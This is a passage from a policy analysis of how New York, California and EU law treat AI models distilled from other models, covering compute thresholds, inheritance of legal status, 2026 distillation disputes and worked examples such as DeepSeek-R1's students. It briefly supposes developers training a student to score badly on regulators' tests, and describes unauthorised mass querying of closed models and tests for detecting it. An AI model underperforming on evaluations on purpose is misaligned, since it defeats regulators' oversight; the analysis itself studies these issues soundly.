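New York could revive the idea. The new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, a power that DWT contrasts with California's narrower arrangement. The office probably could not use this power to regulate a student below 10^26 operations, because the statute fixes that threshold. It might be able to count the computing a teacher uses to generate training data toward the student's total, since the statute lists computing that the total "shall include" without saying that the list is complete. A more promising route is for the office to recommend changes to the law in its annual report, due from January 2028.

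### Models that start from another model's weights

Legislators have paid more attention to models that start from another model's weights. New York's amended Act uses SB 53's definition of training compute, so a modified model's total includes compute from the original training run.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The result is a frontier model because the original run counts toward its total, but the company probably has no duties.

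New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The company used only what its fine-tuning required, so it does not become a frontier developer, even though the modified model inherits its status from the original weights.

A company that modifies its own frontier model has used all of the compute itself, so it has duties for the modified version. If it cuts a frontier model down to a tenth of its size and retrains it, the small model is probably still a frontier model. If it instead trains a model of that small size from scratch on text generated by the frontier model, the new model is not a frontier model, because the teacher's training was neither the student's original run nor a modification of the student. New York and California therefore distinguish between reusing a model's weights and training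 on its outputs, as the European Commission does.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further in regulating copies. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with limited fine-tuning and a copy combined with other software. The bill required the original developer to take care that these derivatives did not cause critical harm. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. Every kind of derivative started from a copy of the weights, so a student trained from scratch did not qualify. The first version of the bill might still have covered some students, because it also applied to models likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators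 later removed that test.

Under paragraphs 60 to 63 of the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the invented teacher, a third is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 4.2 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. The new provider's documentation need only cover its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the provider takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified one.

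A regulator could borrow the one-third test as a floor for distilled students, but it would rarely matter in the EU. A student of the hypothetical teacher would have to use 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of its own to reach the floor, which would already put it at the systemic-risk threshold. The test would cover additional models only when the teacher had used between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | If a model starts from another's weights | If a model learns from another's outputs |
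|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No special rule | Status passes if the student costs over $5 million and has similar capabilities |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The original training run counts | No provision for the teacher's training or status |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Copies are derivatives, and heavy fine-tuning creates a new covered model | No provision in the final bill |
| EU guidelines | The original compute counts, but a modifier becomes the provider only after a significant change | Only the generation of private data counts, at the upper threshold |

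### Whether an in-house student is the same model

Paragraph 23 of the EU guidelines might let a student share its teacher's status without any new rule. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. Any further development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission mentions distillation in this context.

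If an in-house student is a later stage of its teacher, the two are legally one model. The student would then have systemic-risk status because the teacher does, even though paragraph 122 excludes the teacher's training from the student's compute. This would also apply when a company keeps the teacher private, because selling the student would place the shared model on the market, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

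The argument works well for a student that the company makes by pruning the teacher, because the student continues from the teacher's weights and so from its pre-training run. It works badly for a student trained from scratch, like the invented student, which had its own pre-training run on a trillion tokens. On the Commission's account, such a run starts a new lifecycle. A student that starts from the weights of another company's base model is even harder to regard as the same model as its teacher.

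Paragraph 122 also counts against a broad reading. In it, the Commission says that a parent model may or may not coincide with the model in question, which implies that a teacher and its student can be different models. If every in-house student were the same model as its teacher, the exclusion for parent models would achieve little for a company that trained both, because the teacher's pre-training would already be part of that one model's history. Paragraph 23's mention of distillation makes better sense if it refers to a provider using distillation to improve a model it has already pre-trained, or to compress that model while keeping some of its weights.

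Companies might accept the broad reading, because a provider could notify the Commission once and keep one set of documents for a whole range of models. If the teacher was on the market before 2 August 2025, the provider might also claim that a student released in 2026 is part of that older model and has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission would then have to explain why two models with very different sizes and abilities are one model for some purposes and two for others. No court has considered the point, and the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail.

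### Weak students and the growing number of models

A rule that passes on legal status without testing capability treats all of a teacher's students alike. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, one student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces came fairly close to R1 in mathematics, while another scored less than a third as high as R1. The first student might reasonably be subject to some of its teacher's duties. The second is hard to describe as the same kind of model, and a regulator who spent time on it would have less time for more capable models.

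New York's requirement of "similar or equivalent capabilities" would have excluded the weaker student, but it is hard to apply to the better one. The largest student in the study by Boizard and colleagues nearly matched its teacher on multiple-choice questions but was well behind on open-ended mathematics. A developer who wanted to avoid the law would cite the mathematics results, and an attorney general could cite the multiple-choice scores. Overall similarity may also be the wrong test for safety. If a student matches its teacher at finding software vulnerabilities but is much worse at everything else, regulators should judge it by that ability.

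The test cannot come before training either, because nobody knows how capable the student is until it exists. But most of the duties in the 2025 Act applied before deployment, so a developer could have trained the student, tested it against the teacher and complied before release. The regulator would lose advance notice, though that matters less for a distilled student.

A rebuttable presumption handles the uncertainty better than a fixed definition. The law would presume that a student shares its teacher's status if the developer deliberately trained it on the teacher's outputs and the student exceeded some minimum threshold. The developer could rebut this by showing that the student was much less capable in the areas relevant to the law. The procedure would be familiar, since the EU already lets providers contest the presumption based on compute. The developer would have to do the testing,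 since it has the model and knows how it was made.

Developers could exploit this arrangement by training a student to do badly on the tests, so the regulator should choose the tests and keep some private. The floor is also hard to set. New York's $5 million was high enough to exempt even a very capable small student, while a floor of a few thousand dollars would make many small companies prove that their models are weak. A floor based on the number of users might suit small students better, but the developer would know that number only after release.

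Inheritance would also increase the number of regulated models, and the regulator could not predict by how much for open-weight teachers. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's upper threshold within months. If each of 30 such models had ten students, status inheritance without a floor would raise the total from 30 to 330, before counting students of students. New York's limit of one generation restricted this growth but created the loophole for intermediate models.

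The burden depends on what each extra model requires, though. Full risk assessments for 300 students would overwhelm most regulators, but the number matters much less if each student's developer only has to add a page to the teacher's documentation.

### Regulating the family or the company

If regulation covered model families, a company would prepare one risk assessment for a teacher and all the students it had distilled from that teacher, and update the assessment when a new student differed in some important way. It might test the most capable member of the family thoroughly and test the others for particular differences, such as weaker safeguards or an open-weight release. The company could not assume that a student was as safe as its teacher, because a student may learn an ability without learning to refuse dangerous requests.

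The American laws already pass on legal status to a small extent. Under the amended RAISE Act, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A pruned student could easily count as a substantially modified version. A company could voluntarily include students trained from scratch, but the statute does not require it to.

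Family rules work best inside one company. A company that trains a student on another developer's open-weight model can't see the teacher's full risk assessment or control what the teacher's developer does next, so it would make little sense to treat the two companies as joint managers of a single family.

A broader option, which Epoch AI and its co-authors also raise, is to regulate the company itself. A company that had trained a frontier model would then need to manage the risks of all its capable models, regardless of whether a given student had passed a threshold or how much it had learned from its teacher.

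New York and California partly take this approach. Their heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must assess the risks of using their frontier models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. Using a private teacher to write training text for a student counts as internal use, so a company cannot avoid these duties by declining to sell the teacher. The state laws are clearer on this point than the EU's.

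The student itself is still outside these laws if it is below 10^26. The amended New York Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of an incident "involving a frontier model", and the duty to report also covers only incidents involving such models. If criminals used a distilled student to attack a power grid, its developer might not have to report the attack, although it could have to if they had used the teacher. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, California's law encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their other foundation models but does not require them to.

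New York's 2025 text came closer to regulating the company than its wording suggests, because the large-developer test exempted most outsiders. The distillation clause would mainly have extended a frontier company's existing duties to the larger students it made. A legislature could keep that effect without the difficult definition by requiring incident reporting and basic testing for any foundation model that a large frontier developer releases and that learned from one of its frontier models. The company knows which models those are and already has staff and a safety framework for the teacher.

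The choice of company-level test would still matter. City & State points out that many AI companies have raised millions or billions of dollars from investors but have little or no revenue, and that Chinese developers generally earn less than American ones. The $500 million revenue test can miss these companies, while the 2025 spending test would have covered any that had spent enough on frontier models. Neither test covers a company that has never trained a frontier model but makes a capable student from someone else's.

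## Teachers owned by another company

A company that distills a capable student from someone else's model may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train the teacher. Any rule that makes the student inherit the teacher's compute or legal status then depends on information held by the teacher's owner, which may be a competitor or may consider the student stolen.

### Five relationships

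The table shows how the position of the student's developer depends on its access to the teacher, assuming the law makes the student inherit something from its teacher.

| Teacher | What the student's developer can know about its training compute | Who else could supply the figure | Who would bear the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own model | The exact figure, from training logs | Nobody else needs to | The developer |
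| A partner's model, used under contract | Whatever the contract entitles it to | The partner | Usually the company that releases the student |
| Another company's open-weight model | The parameter count, and often the number of training tokens | The owner or outside researchers | The student's developer |
| A closed model, queried with permission | The text it received and the price it paid | The owner | The student's developer |
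| A closed model, queried against its terms | The same, but declaring it admits the breach | The owner, who may also have records of the queries | The student's developer, if a regulator can prove the link |

A teacher owned by a partner causes little trouble if the student's developer refuses to sign the contract until it knows the teacher's training compute. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that has another company develop a model and then places it on the market is responsible as the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Responsibility is less clear if the teacher's owner trains the student on its own machines and never hands over the weights. In a footnote on fine-tuning through an API, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may decide who has modified a model, and the same reasoning could apply here.

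Developers who query a closed model know the least about its training compute, even when they have permission to use it. The academics who trained s1, a small reasoning model, on text from Google's Gemini could count the tokens they received but not the operations used to train Gemini. Toner notes that companies largely accept this kind of research as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

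Putting the duty on the owner of an outside teacher would make little sense. When a company heavily modifies someone else's model, the Commission holds that company responsible for the result because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the risks will change. A teacher's owner is even less able to foresee them, because it may not know that the student exists. The Commission's guidelines also let a model's owner avoid responsibility for products that other companies sell in the EU if the owner has clearly ruled out distribution and use there. Terms of service that forbid training on a model's outputs could have a similar effect.

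### Finding the teacher's compute

The teacher's owner is the most accurate source for the teacher's training compute. In the EU, a provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained the model and give the AI Office that documentation on request, and the Commission must keep business secrets confidential. The AI Office could therefore check the teacher's compute and tell the student's developer only whether the teacher is above the threshold, which is all the developer needs under status inheritance. If the law instead required adding the two models' compute, the student's developer could submit its own figures and the AI Office could calculate the total.

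This would not work for every teacher. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty, and a company that has never offered its teacher in the EU may have no obligations to the AI Office. Toner suggests having an independent auditor examine sensitive safety information at the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor could certify a teacher's compute the same way, but the owner has no commercial reason to pay for this, especially if the certificate would help a rival.

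Outsiders can estimate an open-weight teacher's training compute reasonably well if its owner has published the number of training tokens. If not, the EU's rules on training data may help a little. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary that places the amount of training text in one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

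The middle band is too wide for estimating compute. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, it covers 2.4 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The top band is more useful, because a dense model with more than about 167 billion parameters and more than 10 trillion training tokens must have used over 10^25 FLOP. An outsider could therefore show that the invented teacher is above the threshold without knowing its exact compute. This doesn't work for a closed model whose owner keeps its size secret.

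The price of queries is a much worse guide to the compute used to generate the text. If a developer buys 1 billion tokens from the hypothetical teacher at $10 per million, it pays $10,000. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assume, that money would buy about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The teacher used only 8 × 10^20 FLOP to write the text, so the estimate based on price is about 18 times too high. The rest of the price covers idle chips, staff, earlier research and profit.

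Prices also change even when the model stays the same. According to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026), OpenAI cut the API prices of two GPT-5.6 models by up to 80% within weeks of launching them. A price-based estimate of the compute used to generate the same text would have fallen by the same percentage. At best, the price gives an upper limit on generation compute, assuming the owner doesn't sell at a loss. It gives almost no information about the teacher's training compute, because the owner spreads that cost over an unknown number of customers.

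### Paragraph 64 as a model for a default

When nobody can supply or estimate the figure, the law could fill the gap with a default. The EU guidelines already contain one for the one-third test, which decides when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. Under paragraph 64, if the company cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

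- If the original model has systemic-risk status, the modifier becomes the provider above a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The default is usually stricter than the real figure. A third of the invented teacher's compute is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that fine-tuned the teacher with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would become a provider only if it did not know the teacher's compute. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out the true figure. However, the default may be more lenient for a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk although its compute was well below 10^25 FLOP.

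Paragraph 64 applies to a company that modifies an existing model. It does not cover distillation, because a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs is a new model. Its figure is a limit on the modifier's own compute, whereas a default for distillation would be an amount added to the student's total. Such a default would also have no use at present, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model.

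A legislator borrowing the idea would have to be careful, because a low default has the opposite effect in distillation. Suppose the law added a third of 10^25 FLOP to the total of any student whose teacher has systemic-risk status but unknown compute. The hypothetical student's total would be about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10^25 if its developer knew the teacher's actual compute, so developers would have an incentive not to ask for that figure.

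If the default were the full 10^25, every student of such a teacher would be over the threshold, as under status inheritance. Developers would then have a reason to ask for the true figure, but it could help them only if the law added just part of it, or if the Commission had designated a teacher whose compute was below 10^25. A high default would also let the teacher's owner burden a competitor by refusing to answer. The default would be more workable if the owner had to report the figure to the regulator. The law should also apply the default only once per student, since three unknown teachers counted at a third of the threshold each would be enough to reach 10^25.

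### Fairness to small firms

A small firm could reasonably complain that inheritance counts compute the firm never bought toward its model's total. Defenders of inheritance could reply that who paid for the teacher doesn't change how dangerous the student is.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the EU does not treat small firms this way even when they copy a model's weights. Suppose the hypothetical teacher were open-weight. A firm that fine-tuned it with 10^23 FLOP would have no provider duties, even though the resulting model would be nearly identical to the teacher and its compute total would include all of the teacher's. If the same firm instead trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the teacher's outputs, full inheritance would subject the firm to the systemic-risk duties, although the student would probably be much weaker than the fine-tuned copy.

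One good reason to treat a student differently from a fine-tuned copy is that the copy still has a provider, the teacher's owner, who has assessed the original model, while the student may not have been assessed by anyone. That justifies requiring an assessment of the student, but the distiller could do this without taking on every duty the teacher's owner has. A modifier has to document only its own changes, and a distiller's duties could similarly cover only the student, its training data and any safeguards lost in training.

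EU law already distinguishes by ownership when models share weights. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies, so an original provider that modifies its own model keeps its duties. An exemption for teachers owned by another company would extend this distinction to distillation.

But such an exemption would favour companies that use a rival's model over those that use their own. Casper and colleagues would exempt open-weight teachers, so a company with an equally good teacher of its own would have a regulatory reason to download a competitor's instead. Switching would make the company dependent on the competitor's licence without improving safety. The incentive is weaker if the company's own teacher is much better, or if its existing safety team can handle the extra duties cheaply.

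Extending the exemption to closed teachers would be worse. It would most benefit a developer that trained on a leading closed model against its terms, because that model might be far better than any open-weight one. Exempting only teachers used with permission would base the rule on something that doesn't affect what the student can do. Lee argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that a developer's legal position depends on how it accessed the teacher and which contracts or statutes limited that access. A court can use those facts to settle financial claims, but a safety regulator needs information about the student itself.

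Small firms need relief because they have little money and few staff. A test of the developer's resources, like the spending test in New York's original Act, or a lighter set of duties would address that directly. An exemption for outside teachers would not help small firms that own their teachers, and it would also help large companies that use a rival's model.

### The 2026 disputes

All of this depends on the student's developer naming its teacher. In 2026, American AI companies accused several Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission, and at least one of those developers denied it.

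In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three had responded publicly by the time the article was published. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Google reported an increase in such activity without naming anyone, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

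Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attribution of the exchanges, which it based on its own account and network records and, in some cases, information from other companies. These records are good evidence of who sent the queries but weaker evidence of which model, if any, the developer trained on the answers. The evidence linking the queries to a particular model is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training and compared the timing with MiniMax's published plans.

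A count of exchanges also combines different uses. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, having it grade answers against a set of criteria. The student then learns from Claude's scores and may never be trained on text Claude wrote. Only some rules on distillation would cover this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, so a regulator would want to examine the records itself.

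Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. She said it was unclear from public information how much this had helped them, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers had kept up. She also pointed out that the three American companies regarded the distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

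American security agencies took a stronger view in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3 and that Alibaba used it to improve its Qwen family.

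To apply an inheritance rule, a regulator needs this kind of link to a particular model. If the rule passes on less than the teacher's full compute, the regulator also needs to know how much the teacher contributed. Developers all over the world have trained students on R1 and Qwen. If the agencies are right, those students would have closed American models as their teachers' teachers, and the students' developers could not find out how much compute went into the American models.

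The reported volumes also suggest that generation compute matters little here. If each exchange produced 10,000 tokens and the teacher used 1 trillion parameters per token, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would have taken about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the EU's upper threshold. Both assumptions are probably high, since the agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that by September Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million suspect exchanges. On the same assumptions, those would have taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, shared among several developers. Queries on this scale would rarely take a student over the threshold unless the law also counted the teacher's training.

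A developer may deny having used another company's model as a teacher, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to eWeek. Moonshot rejected this and told Chinese media in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. OpenAI later linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, but *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) still reported Moonshot's denial in December. Both sides could be partly right, since a developer can both improve the architecture and use a teacher. If the law relied on Moonshot's declaration, it would treat K3 as having no outside teacher.

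### Government action since April

The US government has concentrated on punishing unauthorised distillation. In April the administration promised a crackdown (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). The same month, House Republicans proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill had evidently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

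A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is more relevant to attribution. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reported in October that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, 180 days to start work with companies on a definition of "distillation attacks" and on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill is aimed at security, but a shared definition and standards could help a regulator trace a student's teacher. The Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres and does not address which model a student was distilled from.

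None of these measures would add a teacher's compute to a student's total, and the threat of sanctions makes it harder for any other law to do so. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese firms could face sanctions for covert, large-scale distillation that amounted to theft. A Chinese firm that names an American teacher to a safety regulator might be supplying evidence for sanctions against itself.

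Some developers have so far been fairly open about which models they distill. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, many of which describe using American models to make training data. Distillation is not illegal, and Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique. If naming a teacher becomes dangerous, developers will probably stop publishing this information, and regulators will lose one of their best sources on how models are related.

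To encourage honest declarations, a legislator could let developers report teachers confidentially and bar the regulator from sharing the information with trade officials or competitors. American companies would object to a rule that protected developers who had broken their terms. The legislator would have to decide whether learning about the student mattered more than punishing its developer.

### What EU providers must declare

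Section 2.5 of the European Commission's template requires providers in the EU to state publicly whether they trained a model directly on the outputs of another AI model, including through distillation. A provider must name any general-purpose model on the market whose outputs it used and link to that model's own summary if one is available. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must provide information that includes, where necessary, a general description of their training data.

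The duty covers open-source models. It also covers feedback from another model during reinforcement learning, so a provider that used Claude to grade its student's answers should declare it. Using a model only to clean or label existing data does not count. Because each summary links to the teacher's, a reader could in principle trace a chain of teachers back several generations. The Commission says this information may help users and companies understand how others have used their models.

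The template does not require the information a compute rule would need. Providers do not have to state a teacher's training compute, how many tokens it generated or at what stage of training they used those tokens. A teacher that generated a few thousand examples is listed in the same way as one that generated the whole dataset.

A teacher can also go unnamed when its text comes from someone else's dataset. If the provider commissions the data from a contractor, it must still name the teacher. If it downloads a public dataset, it reports the dataset in a different section, and must name the dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type. If it buys an existing private dataset, a general description may be enough. A developer could therefore hide a teacher by buying its text from a broker, provided the broker had not made the text to order.

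The extra time for older models also applies to the summary, and their providers may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or too burdensome to recover. For newer models, the AI Office can check the summary and demand corrections, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A false answer about a teacher is therefore a breach of EU law even if the distillation was legal. The AI Office already has a reason to investigate lineage without an inheritance rule, but it still has to prove that the answer was false.

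### Testing a student for its teacher

When a developer denies using a teacher, a regulator can look for traces of the teacher in the student's behaviour. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* describes a test that does this, although it can miss a student distilled from two models on the test's list of possible teachers.

Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false matches if few models had learned from the teacher. Suppose a test detects 90% of a teacher's students and wrongly flags 5% of other models. If a regulator tests 400 models, of which 20 are students, it will correctly identify 18 and wrongly flag 19. The regulator could use these results to decide which developers to question, but could not impose duties based on a match alone.

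A regulator might find a real resemblance between two models and still accuse the wrong developer of distillation. If DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of American models, as the agencies allege, R1's students might resemble those American models even though the students' developers never queried them. A student may also pick up a popular chatbot's habits from ordinary web pages. Closed teachers are harder to check over time because companies retire old versions, and a regulator cannot compare a student with a model it can no longer run.

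A correct match does not establish that the student gained much ability either. A test based on style could identify ChatGPT as the teacher of a far weaker model, like the imitators that Gudibande and colleagues trained. A test based on the teacher's factual quirks might also miss a student that had learned the teacher's skills but few of its facts.

A regulator would have a stronger case if it combined a match with the owner's query records and the student's training logs. The logs matter most because, of the three, only they can show what the developer trained on. Toner suggests that American investigators look for internal emails and memos that describe distillation plans. The European Commission has the power to demand information from providers, so it could obtain a developer's data records after a suspicious match.

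A teacher's owner would probably have to bring its query records to the AI Office informally, because the Act gives only downstream providers, the companies that build products on a model, the right to lodge a complaint. The AI Office would need to check the records carefully, since an owner could use a weak accusation to burden a competitor. A developer with good records of the student's training data could answer such an accusation quickly.

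## The rules applied to models distilled in 2025

Developers rarely train a student from scratch on a teacher's text alone, as the invented company did. They usually also train it on trillions of tokens of ordinary data. This section applies the rules to four families of such models from the first half of 2025: the small models that DeepSeek distilled alongside R1, the academic model s1, Alibaba's small Qwen3 models and Meta's Llama 4. All were released before 2 August 2025, so their providers would have until August 2027 to meet any EU duties for them.

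Several of these models and their teachers are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the compute formulas use only the active parameters. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

### DeepSeek-R1's six students

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025 together with six smaller models trained on reasoning traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, each on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek ran each student through them two or three times. Three quarters of the examples were maths or programming problems.

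An intermediate version of R1, not the finished model, wrote the reasoning examples. DeepSeek had it answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, some reused from V3's training data, and trained both R1 and the six students on the same combined dataset.

The teacher started from V3's base model, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute added by the reasoning training is less certain. Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, and Erben and colleagues made a similar estimate for R1. DeepSeek's own figures suggest less. It used 147,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, the dataset and R1 together, while *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives 2.788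 million for V3. If the chips ran equally fast, the reasoning work added about 5%. These estimates put the teacher's total between 3.5 × 10^24 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's upper threshold.

R1 also had a teacher, R1-Zero, which generated the traces from which DeepSeek prepared R1's first few thousand training examples. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours, and DeepSeek could arguably leave those 101,000 hours out of R1's total under the European Commission's exclusion for parent models. DeepSeek also says that V3's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it denies deliberately adding synthetic OpenAI data in the final phase of pre-training. Including the compute used to train those models would require figures from OpenAI.

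The table gives each student's training compute, including that of its base model, and its scores on two tests. AIME is a maths competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is the set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
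| Llama, 8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70B | 6.6 × 10^24 | 70.0% | 65.2% |

The Qwen figures are based on an assumed 18 trillion training tokens, because *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3 used 36 trillion, twice as many as its predecessor. They exclude some extra maths training for the two smallest Qwen base models. The Llama figures are based on an assumed 15.6 trillion tokens, the number implied by Wani and colleagues' estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model.

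Almost all of this compute went into the base models. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.07% of its total. The teacher needed about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to write the examples that DeepSeek kept. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU hours to create the dataset, including the discarded answers. That would be about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP at V3's training speed, and probably less in practice. Adding the compute used to generate the data therefore barely changes the student's total.

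DeepSeek made its distilled models by modifying other companies' models with less than a thousandth of the compute originally used to train them. Under the Commission's one-third test, that is too little to make DeepSeek the provider of the distilled models. An inheritance rule would have to override that test to give DeepSeek any duties for them.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base to reason without a teacher, using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the distilled model, and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, seven points below it. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than twice as much as fine-tuning the distilled model. Excluding the teacher's compute would therefore give the weaker model a slightly higher total than the distilled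 one.

Adding all the teacher's training compute brings the 32-billion-parameter student to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest student comes to 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the estimate for R1 and on whether the student's Llama base was trained on 15 or 15.6 trillion tokens. This range is narrower than the 30% error the Commission tolerates, so DeepSeek could honestly have reported a figure on either side of the threshold. If the total were above the threshold, the Llama student would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, which did better on AIME and in programming contests, would not.

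The proposal by Casper and colleagues produces a stranger total. DeepSeek would count the compute used to train R1, because it owned R1, but could leave out the compute used to train the open-weight Llama model that the student started from. Nearly all of the student's total would then come from R1, which supplied 4.3 billion tokens, and none from Meta's training of the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens.

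### s1 and its undisclosed teacher

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a good reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API to produce a reasoning trace and an answer for each. After removing badly formatted examples and questions that two Qwen models could already solve, they chose 1,000 that covered a wide range of subjects and tended to need long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

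If each chip performed 390 trillion operations per second, a speed Meta reports for Llama 4, the fine-tuning took about 1 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about three millionths of the compute used to train the base model, yet the AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then raised the score to 56.7%, without using any more training compute, by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it think for longer.

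The teacher's output mattered less than how the researchers selected it. Training on all 59,000 traces was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. Picking examples at random, or by length or diversity alone, cut the AIME score by about 30% on average. Only 53.6% of the chosen traces reached a correct answer, so the student probably learned how to work through problems using knowledge it already had.

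The Commission would count the compute used to generate all 59,029 traces if the data were private, but the researchers published the data, so the exemption for public datasets probably applies. Even if Gemini used a trillion parameters per token and wrote 5,000 tokens per question, generation would have taken only about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of the base model's compute.

Under a full teacher-inclusive count, s1 would pass 10^25 FLOP if training Gemini Flash Thinking took more than about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Google has not disclosed the figure, so the result would depend on the legal default for unknown compute. Status inheritance has the same problem. It is also complicated by Google's practice of distilling its Flash models from larger ones, because Gemini Flash Thinking may have been below the threshold while its own teacher was above it.

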